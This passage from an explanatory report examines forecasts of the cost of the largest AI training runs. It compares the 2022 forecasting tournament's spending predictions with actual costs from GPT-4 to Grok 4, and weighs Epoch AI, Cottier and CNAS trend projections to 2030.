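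Spending growth made the largest difference. Under Cotra's assumptions, the cost of a run reaches her cap of 1 percent of GDP shortly before 2050, at around $500 billion. At the superforecasters' growth rate, it would be near $300 million by then. This more than thousandfold difference only roughly halves the probability of transformative AI, because estimates of the required compute span so many orders of magnitude that even a small budget would be enough at the low end. Hadshar notes that a reader who believes the lower estimates could accept the tournament's spending forecasts and still expect transformative AI soon.

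### The effect on the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's model works in a similar way but estimates the required compute from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. In a companion piece, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar replaced the model's inputs for spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament's figures. The model draws random samples, so its output varies slightly between runs, and the probabilities here are averages of five runs.

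| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Median year of arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Here too, spending growth affected the timelines most, closely followed by the pace of algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly mattered. The experts and Epoch AI both started at $60 million, yet their median dates are sixteen years apart. An error in the growth rate would therefore change these timelines by decades, far more than an error in the 2024 forecast would.

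### Why participants would have rejected these timelines

The participants never forecast how much compute transformative AI would need. Based on their comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they would be unlikely to accept either model's assumptions. Their answers to a survey at the end of the tournament support this. FRI asked for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by more than 15 percent. The median superforecaster said 3.75 percent and the median expert said 16 percent. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35 percent by 2070 and the Direct Approach gives 53 percent.

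The definition accounts for some of that gap. Even if someone could afford enough compute, they might not build the system, and the economy might not then grow by 15 percent in a year. When FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or have a comparable economic effect, superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance by 2070 and experts 25 percent. FRI also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median as 1 percent by 2030 and 20.5 percent by 2050, almost the same as the 20 percent from Cotra's model for 2050.

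The survey answers were not fully consistent either. Experts gave a 16 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2070 but only a 10 percent chance by 2100, even though growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. About 26 percent of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or more, while 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. These inconsistencies show that respondents were not firmly committed to their long-range forecasts, but they are much too small to explain the difference between 3.75 percent and 35 percent.

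Superforecasters' low spending forecasts may be partly a result of their long AI timelines, so putting those forecasts into these models may not provide independent evidence for long timelines. Cotra's spending growth after 2025 assumes a company that believes a larger run could produce transformative AI. Superforecasters predicted what would actually happen, and most of them thought transformative AI very unlikely for decades. Someone with that view has little reason to expect companies to spend $100 billion on a run.

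## Why the 2022 forecasts were low and how they compare with what happened

GPT-4 probably cost more to train than the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before the tournament's 31 October deadline for revising forecasts, but did not announce the model until March 2023 and never published the cost.

How far GPT-4 exceeded the median depends on the definition of cost. Renting the chips would have cost about $78 million, more than twice the median and slightly above the group's 95th percentile of $70 million. The amortised cost of $40 million is close to the median. It comes to roughly $36 million in the 2021 dollars that participants probably used, because US consumer prices rose about 12 percent between 2021 and 2023. The rental figure is the fairer comparison, because the teams started from rental costs. By 2023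 Hadshar already considered the 2024 forecast inaccurate, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the largest run to date.

Costs passed the 2030 forecasts soon afterward. Question 46 asks about the largest experiment by the end of 2030, so any earlier run sets a minimum for the answer. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, nearly three times the higher of the two groups' medians for 2030 and about twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $250 million. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, but even $160 million would exceed the lower median of about $100 million.

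### Arguments for low spending that events refuted

One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, pointing out that AlphaZero, from 2017, and PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, had cost about the same. Another team suggested that companies had spent too little before and were now reaching diminishing returns. The largest published runs had grown slowly since 2018, but DeepMind's game-playing systems were unusually expensive for their time, and the growth among other models is harder to see in a comparison that starts from them. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the rental cost of a run rose about 17-fold in little more than two years.

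A team also expected the end of "easy money" to reduce spending, and mentioned cuts at Meta and Google. Cotra shared this concern, which was reasonable in 2022. But Google announced Gemini Ultra at the end of 2023, and renting the chips to train it would have cost an estimated $191 million. General cost-cutting was a poor guide to what a company would spend on its most important model.

Some forecasters doubted that larger models would earn much. One team wrote that perhaps "the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off" and companies would soon stop. Instead, companies spent more, and customers paid for the results. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. This revenue does not prove that every large run paid for itself, but it makes it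 hard to argue that companies were spending mainly for status.

Several teams thought that cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of existing models would offset the growth in model size. One team expected these improvements to reduce the cost of training a large language model in the near term. On related questions, the superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and the compute needed for a given result in image classification to halve every 1.6 years. If both rates applied to language models, the cost of repeating a result would fall by about 45 percent a year.

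Companies used the savings from cheaper computing to train better models instead of spending less to repeat old results. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the amount of computing a dollar of chip rental could buy rose nearly fourfold, while the compute used in training rose 24-fold.

### Arguments for low spending that remain open

The team that considered the growth in spending unsustainable cited Carey's calculation for AI Impacts. On the trend Carey described, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' total budgets. The team was right that this could not happen. But $200 billion is nearly six thousand times the superforecasters' median for 2024, so spending could have grown much more slowly than Carey's trend and still exceeded that median at a cost a company could easily afford. The argument is stronger for 2030, because the largest runs now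 cost enough for budgets to matter.

A more specific concern was a shortage of training data. In early 2022, DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. One team concluded that there was too little data to properly train models with much more than 100 billion parameters, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

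At 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model needs 2 trillion tokens. GPT-4 processed almost 13 trillion, and its training took about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. The prediction about GPT-4 was therefore wrong, but text is still finite, and a larger supply in 2022 does not mean there will be enough for the runs of 2030. Another team suggested at the time that developers could turn to other data, such as video. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problems repeatedly and needs less new human writing.

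A third possibility was that AI systems would become modular, with companies training many smaller parts and coordinating them, so total spending could rise a good deal while each experiment stayed small. Instead, the largest training runs grew between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was still the largest known run fourteen months after its release, which could reflect either secrecy or a real shift towards smaller runs. One team doubted that a "single AI experiment" would be a coherent idea by 2050, because developers might improve the same model for years instead of training a new one from scratch.

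Participants also agreed that experiments lasting more than a few months were unwise, and one team wondered whether this would limit the cost of a run. A time limit does so only if a company cannot add more chips. A chip that rents for $2 an hour costs $4,320 over 90 days, and completing the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 in that time would require about 114,000 chips. A company with ten times as many chips could spend ten times as much in the same period. The limit on cost in 2030 therefore depends on how large a cluster companies can build and operate as one machine.

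The efficiency argument also had a longer-term version, in which costs level off or fall after 2030. Nobody can test that yet.

### Arguments for higher spending

The participants who gave higher forecasts argued that companies would spend more as AI created more value. Revenue has since grown faster than many forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd found that they passed that level by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year.

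However, revenue cannot explain the first large increase, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI was spending money because it expected income later. In 2020, Cotra had predicted this kind of early spending.

One team emphasised competition between "players with deep pockets". This argument has held up well, even for companies that did not yet exist. xAI, which trained Grok 4, was founded in 2023, after the tournament had ended. A forecaster who looked only at the budgets and plans of the leading companies of 2022 would have missed xAI.

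National projects have had less effect so far. A team thought governments might fund AI as they funded the atomic bomb or the Large Hadron Collider, either jointly or in a competition between the United States and China. Private companies paid for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, so spending passed the forecasts without such a project. Governments could still start one before 2030.

The most extreme argument was that AI would speed up its own development or the whole economy. One participant used this argument to give what a team called "astronomical numbers." There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates,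 on 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent earlier.

The economic explosion has not happened. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. Faster research could also lower the cost of a run by uncovering cheaper training methods, or raise it by uncovering reasons to train larger models.

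### What caused the error

Participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2023 and before OpenAI had revealed anything substantial about GPT-4. Secrecy can explain much of the error for 2024. If $10 million was a typical starting figure, the superforecasters expected costs to multiply by 3.5 by 2024 and by about ten by 2030. The same multipliers applied to GPT-4's rental cost give $270 million for 2024 and $780 million for 2030. The 2024 figure is high enough to cover Gemini Ultra, but the 2030 figure is only 1.6 times the cost of Grok 4, and companies would still have five years to train something larger.

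There was also public evidence that one company was willing to spend far more on AI computing than published training costs suggested. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly about half of it as computing. That half was twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the cost of the largest training run of 2030, though it had to cover more than one run.

Many participants anchored on the current cost, estimating it and then applying what Hadshar calls "a modest multiplier". One team said its main disagreement was between members with low estimates, who started from present costs, and members with high estimates, who followed Cotra in expecting spending to grow quickly towards company budgets and the cost of national megaprojects. Anchoring fits the 2030 error well, because the forecast implied a tenfold rise in eight years, while training costs had risen about tenfold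 every two years since 2009.

The defence of this approach is that most quantities change slowly, so forecasters who stay near the current value are usually right. Cotra started from budgets, and the resulting forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the cost of Grok 4. The $35 million forecast for 2024 was much further off. Google announced Gemini Ultra a year before that deadline, and its estimated cost at rental prices was $191 million, more than five times the forecast.

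The clearest evidence of bad data concerns question 47, on the price of computing. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and complained that many had relied only on an outdated Wikipedia article. Some of them predicted future prices higher than those already available. These errors do not explain the low answers to question 46, because someone who overestimates the price of computing should, if anything, expect a run of a given size to cost more.

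The spending forecasts were low partly because better research arrived too late. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that Epoch AI's model used studies that participants could not have seen. But researchers had published the six-month doubling time for training compute in February 2022, four months before the tournament began. At that rate, compute quadruples each year. The superforecasters' forecast for question 47 implies that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.18 a year, so costs would multiply by about 3.4 each year. In two years, $10 million would become about $115 million. Participants could have done this calculation, but they would have had to trust the broad trend more than the recent plateau in the largest runs.

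Including more AI specialists might have made the forecasts more accurate, since the experts' median for 2024 was closer to the truth than the superforecasters'. But most of those experts worked in other fields, and AI specialists have also made large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Specialists also don't necessarily know companies' budgets, and few outside OpenAI would have known what GPT-4 cost.

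Some readers suspected that superforecasters defer to one another because they learned in earlier tournaments that their colleagues are usually right. Deference may have kept the group from correcting its error, but it does not explain why the forecasts were low to begin with, since the superforecasters' forecasts were even lower before discussion than after it. The fall in the experts' forecasts fits deference better, though dropouts may account for part of it.

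### The 2025 accuracy study

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the participants' short-term forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. On average, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

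Both groups underestimated AI progress. For four AI questions, FRI reports the probability that each group had given to what happened. Three of the questions concern scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerns the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

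| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, sometimes by a wide margin, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but machines captured only 0.01 million.

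Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. FRI partly attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

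It is unclear whether the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored question 46. FRI said the study covered questions that resolved by mid-2025, and the 2024 deadline had passed by then. Its summary mentions "other AI progress indicators" besides benchmarks, and these could include spending, but it gives no result for the cost of the largest experiment. Companies do not disclose these costs, so FRI would probably have needed its panel of experts to decide the answer.

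The finding about trend extrapolation is also hard to apply to this question, because the forecast depends on which trend is extended. Extending the plateau in the largest published runs would have given a forecast of about $10 million for 2024, while extending the growth in compute across many models would have given about $115 million. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million was between the two.

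### Later scores and what a missed forecast shows

Todd found a similar pattern in forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

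Todd's forecasts were among the higher ones on a panel that FRI runs, but two of the five were still much too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd attributes the low forecasts to a problem like the one with question 46. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued.

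Forecasts in earlier contests had also been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. On benchmarks such as MATH, results were in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and superforecasters had expected. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind had the largest errors, while Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated.

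Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, though. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The median was also nearly right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. It was well below the result only for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where it was 20 percentage points too low. These respondents forecast about a year ahead from recent results, which is much easier than forecasting eight years ahead from the published costs of 2022.

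A single miss is weak evidence about a group's skill. Even for perfectly calibrated forecasters, one outcome in twenty will land above their 95th percentile. The superforecasters who answered question 46 all shared the same public information and discussed it together, so their individual misses don't count as separate failures.

The other AI questions add less evidence than their number suggests, because all four outcomes in FRI's table depended on how quickly language models improved. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chance of all four would have been that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. On either assumption, the superforecasters did worse than the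 experts on AI, even though the two groups were equally accurate across all 38 questions. The superforecasters' record on other subjects is therefore a poor reason to prefer their 2022 forecast of AI spending, and their error on AI spending is weak evidence of how well they forecast anything else.

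## Projections from measured cost trends since 2023

In January 2023, three months after the forecasting tournament closed, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a trend in the dollar cost of training, based on more than a hundred AI systems. The tournament's participants had no such trend to use. Epoch AI has since changed its estimate of the growth rate twice, and analysts have extended the trend to 2030 to advise on regulation. Their results depend mostly on which rate they choose. Extrapolating from the cost of Grok 4 at the rates Epoch AI has published for the largest models gives a cost between $6 billion and $480 billion by the end of 2030.

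### The 2023 study

For each of 124 systems released between June 2009 and July 2022, Cottier divided the training compute by price-performance, calculated as follows:

FLOP per dollar = (peak speed ÷ chip price) × share of peak achieved × time in use before replacement.

Cottier assumed that every developer achieved 35 percent of peak speed and replaced its chips after two years. The resulting amortised cost, in 2020 dollars, leaves out electricity, servers and networks. For GPT-3 it is about $1 million, roughly half of Epoch AI's later estimate.

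Cottier obtained chip prices in two ways. One was to use the general trend for graphics chips, whose computing per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. The other was to look up the Nvidia chips that developers had actually used, which was possible for 48 systems. Cottier then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

log₁₀(cost) = a + b × release date,

where b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. General prices gave 0.51 and actual prices gave 0.44. The combined estimate was 0.49, with a 90 percent interval of 0.37 to 0.56, which means that costs roughly tripled each year.

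Costs grew much more slowly for 25 systems since October 2015 that had used unusually large amounts of compute, at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.1 to 0.4), or a factor of about 1.6. Much of the difference came from AlphaGo Zero. By Cottier's estimate, it cost $1.5 million in 2017 and no system exceeded that for about four years, so the trend line for large systems starts high and rises slowly.

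In 2022 the fitted cost was about $80,000 for systems in general and $1 million for large ones. If both trends had continued, the typical system would have cost as much as the largest ones by about 2026, so the two growth rates could not both last. Cottier recognised this problem but still concluded that spending on the largest runs had grown more slowly.

The trend line for all systems projects a cost of $500 million at the start of 2030 (90 percent interval $90 million to $3 billion), and the line for large systems projects $80 million ($6 million to $700 million). Both figures are for a typical system. To project the cost of the most expensive run, Cottier started from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics that was the most expensive system in the data at $3.27 million. If the record cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, it would pass $233 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP in 2021,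 in 2032. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would do so in 2047.

Cottier's own best guess started from $380 million in 2025 and grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, reaching 1 percent of GDP in 2040. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $6 billion at the end of 2030. The starting figure was close to the cost of Grok 4, about $490 million in July 2025, whereas extending the faster trend from Minerva would have given only $100 million. But Cottier reached $380 million by adjusting the data for known biases, partly by intuition, so its accuracy is little evidence for the regression.

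The slow trend among large systems also explains why Epoch AI's Direct Approach timeline model assumes by default that spending grows by 34 to 91 percent a year. This is well within the historical range in the model's documentation, 25.9 to 151.3 percent, which is Cottier's interval of 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude per year converted to percentages.

### The 2024 paper

Cottier and colleagues replaced many of these general assumptions with details of individual runs. They started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had compute estimates and appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They then selected the 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models at their release, excluding fine-tuned versions of models already on the list. To price the hardware, they collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

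The researchers selected models by rank because this method is less sensitive to gaps in the database. If they had instead selected models far above the average, adding a batch of small models would have changed the average and therefore which large models qualified. Using the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten gave similar growth rates.

In the fitted trend, training cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude), with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Release date explains 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The rest reflects differences in cost between frontier models released at about the same time.

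Cottier and colleagues then projected the most expensive model, starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion at the start of 2027.

The same calculation gives amortised costs of $560 million and $2.3 billion, in 2023 dollars, at the ends of the interval. Starting from GPT-4 rather than the fitted line assumes that the most expensive future models will be as far above the average frontier model in cost as GPT-4 was.

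Grok 4's cost of $490 million was above this trend. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have taken the record to about $305 million by July 2025. If the record had kept growing at that rate from Grok 4's cost, it would have passed $1 billion in about May 2026. Amodei had expected even faster growth, saying in April 2024 that someone would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's data is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million.

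### Why the published rate is now 3.5

On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI reports that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, but does not show how it arrived at the figure. An older Epoch AI page, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), still gives a factor of 2.4, although its table now includes Grok 4. The doubling time in the page's title implies a third rate, a factor of 2.8 a year.

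The most likely reason for the increase is a change in which models are counted. The figure of 3.5 is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's separate rates for compute and price-performance, and Epoch's compute rate covers the five largest language models since 2020. The older figure covers the ten largest models of any kind since 2016, including expensive game-playing systems from the early years, which raise the starting point and so lower the measured growth rate.

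The growth rate calculated from Epoch AI's cost table depends heavily on the starting model. Each rate below measures growth from one earlier model to Grok 4, which the table lists at $500 million.

| Earlier model | Release | Cost (2023 dollars) | Growth per year to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | $200,000 | 2.4 times |
| OpenAI Five, which played a video game | December 2019 | $4 million | 2.4 times |
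| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $2 million | 2.9 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | $4 million | 3.6 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 3.0 times |

OpenAI released OpenAI Five and GPT-3 less than six months apart. Starting from OpenAI Five reproduces the old rate, while starting from GPT-3 gives a rate much closer to the new one. A regression uses all the models and is less erratic, but the same choices affect its result.

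The accounting method has a smaller effect on the growth rate, with one exception. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year whether they used rental prices or acquisition costs, which is close to the amortised rate. Assuming faster or slower depreciation changed the cost estimates by 10 to 15 percent but barely affected the growth rate.

The exception is Google's chips, whose cost Cottier and colleagues had to estimate. By their figures, Gemini Ultra cost less than GPT-4 although it used more than twice as much compute. When they excluded models trained on Google's chips, the estimated growth rate rose to 3.0 times a year (2.4 to 3.7), and the trend line fitted the remaining 22 models better.

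The acquisition figure also shows how the choice of models affects the result. Training runs were getting longer by a factor of 1.2 a year, so if amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, cluster prices should have grown by a factor of only 2.0. The measured factor was 2.5, and Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to the two samples containing different models. Over five and a half years, using 2.5 instead of 2.0 more than triples the projected price.

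### What each rate would mean for 2030

The table below starts with Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's cost, $490 million, and applies five growth rates from July 2025 to the end of 2030. It shows how much the result depends on the growth rate and is not a forecast. The costs are amortised and exclude inflation.

| Growth per year | Origin of the rate | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
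| 11% | Superforecasters' 95th percentile figures, 2022 | $0.9 billion |
| 1.6 times | Cottier's trend for large systems, 2023 | $6 billion |
| 1.9 times | Top of the Direct Approach's default range, 2023 | $17 billion |
| 2.4 times | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $60 billion |
| 3.5 times | Epoch AI's dashboard, 2026 | $480 billion |

Raising the assumed annual growth rate from 2.4x to 3.5x multiplies the projected cost by eight. Even the interval that Cottier and colleagues gave for their rate, 2.0x to 2.9x, gives projections from $22 billion to $170 billion. An error in Grok 4's cost matters less. If the true cost was a third of the estimate or three times it, every figure in the table would fall or rise by a factor of three.

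The starting date also matters, because no publicly known run has yet cost more than Grok 4. If there has been no more expensive run, growth would have to restart from $490 million at the end of 2026. At 2.4 times a year, the largest run of 2030 would then cost $16 billion instead of $60 billion.

The highest projection, an amortised cost of $480 billion, is hard to believe. A six-month run might use up 15 to 20 percent of its hardware's value, so the cluster would have to cost $2.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Annual growth of 3.5-fold may describe recent years, but it probably cannot continue through 2030.

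### The Center for a New American Security's projection

Governments have a practical interest in these trends because some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, and because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected costs for this purpose. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, did not fit a line to costs. He combined two of Epoch AI's measured trends, one for the compute of large models, which doubled every 7.0 months, and one for the price-performance of AI chips, which doubled every 25.2 months:

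1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7.

Costs doubled every 9.7 months, or grew about 2.4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues found the same rate three months later by pricing individual runs. The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations used Epoch AI's data on much the same models.

Scharre started from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4's final training run in 2022 cost $50 million, and projected that the largest run would cost $280 million in 2024, $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030, all in 2022 dollars. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time was 7.3 to 13.5 months, which would put the 2030 cost between about $7 billion and $450 billion.

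So far the projection has been too high for publicly known runs. The most expensive known model of 2024 cost $50 million, less than a fifth of the projected figure. The same calculation gives about $650 million for 2025, and Grok 4 cost $490 million.

Scharre expected growth to slow as training costs approached tens of billions of dollars a year, an amount he thought large companies could spend if the payoff was sufficient. In an alternative projection, the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, and the cost reaches $1 billion by 2027, $10 billion by 2033 and $100 billion by 2041. The formula implies about $4 billion for 2030, compared with $50 billion under constant growth. Scharre called the rate of slowing arbitrary, and it is not derived from the data, so the gap between the two figures reflects an assumption about companies' willingness to pay.

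The exact year matters less for Scharre's policy conclusions. On the constant trend, companies could train models with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute before reaching their spending limits in the late 2020s, without government money. Developers restricted to older chips would pay roughly ten times as much by 2027. Better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of matching any model about a thousandfold in five years, so a rule that covered only the most expensive runs would soon miss cheaper models that were just as capable.

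### Epoch AI's three scenarios

The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many models will pass that level and higher ones. The method first projects the largest run of each year:

compute of the largest run = cluster price × computing speed per dollar × length of the run.

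It then assumes how many notable models companies will release and distributes them below the largest run in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. The cluster price is an acquisition cost, so the dollar figures must be converted before they can be compared with those of Scharre or of Cottier and colleagues.

In the median scenario, cluster prices continue to grow about threefold a year, reaching $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters already under construction, and investment levels off at $30 billion. The aggressive scenario reaches $1 trillion because investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

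Converting these prices to amortised costs requires a run length and a depreciation rate. Epoch AI's median run starts at 100 days and lengthens by about 13 percent a year, reaching roughly six months by 2030. Over six months, new hardware loses about 15 percent of its value at the rate Cottier and colleagues used, or 20 percent at the faster rate in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. The costs below exclude electricity.

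| Scenario | Cluster price in 2030 | Hardware value used in a six-month run | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | $4.5–6 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | $30–40 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | $150–200 billion | 528 |

After conversion, Scharre's $50 billion projection is slightly above the median scenario, and the $60 billion projected from Grok 4's cost with growth of 2.4 times a year is higher still. Growth of 3.5 times a year would push the cost above even the aggressive scenario.

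These scenarios rest partly on judgement. Epoch AI first set the median at about $300 billion and the aggressive figure at $2 trillion, then reduced both after calculating how much power all the projected training would need. In March 2025 it also asked 13 of its staff to estimate the investment in the largest run of 2028, and chose trajectories that roughly matched their average answer. The staff knew the historical trend well, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

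The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is less sensitive to investment than one might expect, because by 2030 the largest runs would far exceed that level in every scenario. The count depends heavily on how many models companies release and how they divide compute among them. A regulator could therefore use the median count even while doubting that anyone will build a $200 billion cluster.

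### Reasons to trust the trend

Cottier and colleagues measured growth in training costs over eight years, during which the leading systems changed from translation and game-playing programs to language models. They thought this growth was unlikely to stall within the next few years. Training compute has a longer record, and has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. When Epoch AI tested its model-count method on past data, the method worked fairly well even five years ahead.

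The trend also reflects physical changes that researchers can measure separately. Since 2018, frontier training compute has probably grown mainly because developers use more chips, which is also the main reason the power needed for a frontier run has doubled each year. Prices for AI chips have risen by up to 20 percent a year, so the combined effect should be that cluster prices grow 2.0 to 2.4 times a year. Training runs have also become longer, which raises the expected growth in amortised cost to 2.4 to 2.9 times a year, in line with the measured rate. However, Epoch AI estimates power partly from chip counts, so this comparison checks whether its figures are consistent with one another and does not measure cost independently.

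Company budgets have grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that total compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are evidence that the companies have money for larger training runs, but not that they are spending it on them.

### Reasons to doubt it

The recent end of the trend line depends on very few models. In Epoch AI's table, Grok 4 is the only model that cost more than $50 million, so the statement on the same page that the most advanced models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" rests on that single estimate. The record rose only from $40 million to $50 million between March 2023 and July 2024, then jumped tenfold within a year. Someone fitting the trend in late 2024 would have seen a plateau, much as the superforecasters did in 2022.

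More data may not become available, because leading developers have tended to publish fewer details in recent years. Epoch AI found 70 notable new models from 2023 but could estimate compute for only 44. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database each month. In July 2026 the record was still roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, about the level Grok 4 had set a year earlier. Poleg warns that the record may change as Epoch AI adds estimates.

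The published intervals do not account for models missing from the data. Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5 lies outside the 2024 paper's range of 2.0 to 2.9, so changing the sample and period apparently affected the estimate more than statistical error did.

Other trends suggest that the fastest rate will have to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of newly sold computing power would double each year and eventually exceed 100%.

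A regression also doesn't account for how companies pay for their training runs, so it cannot show when profits, investment or borrowing will run out. Cottier and colleagues wrote that developers would struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believed AI's returns justified the cost. Epoch AI addresses this only briefly in its 2025 scenarios, where it notes that AI revenue had recently grown about as fast as investment and assumes that this will continue.

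## Forecasts of clusters costing $100 billion or more, and the limits on building them

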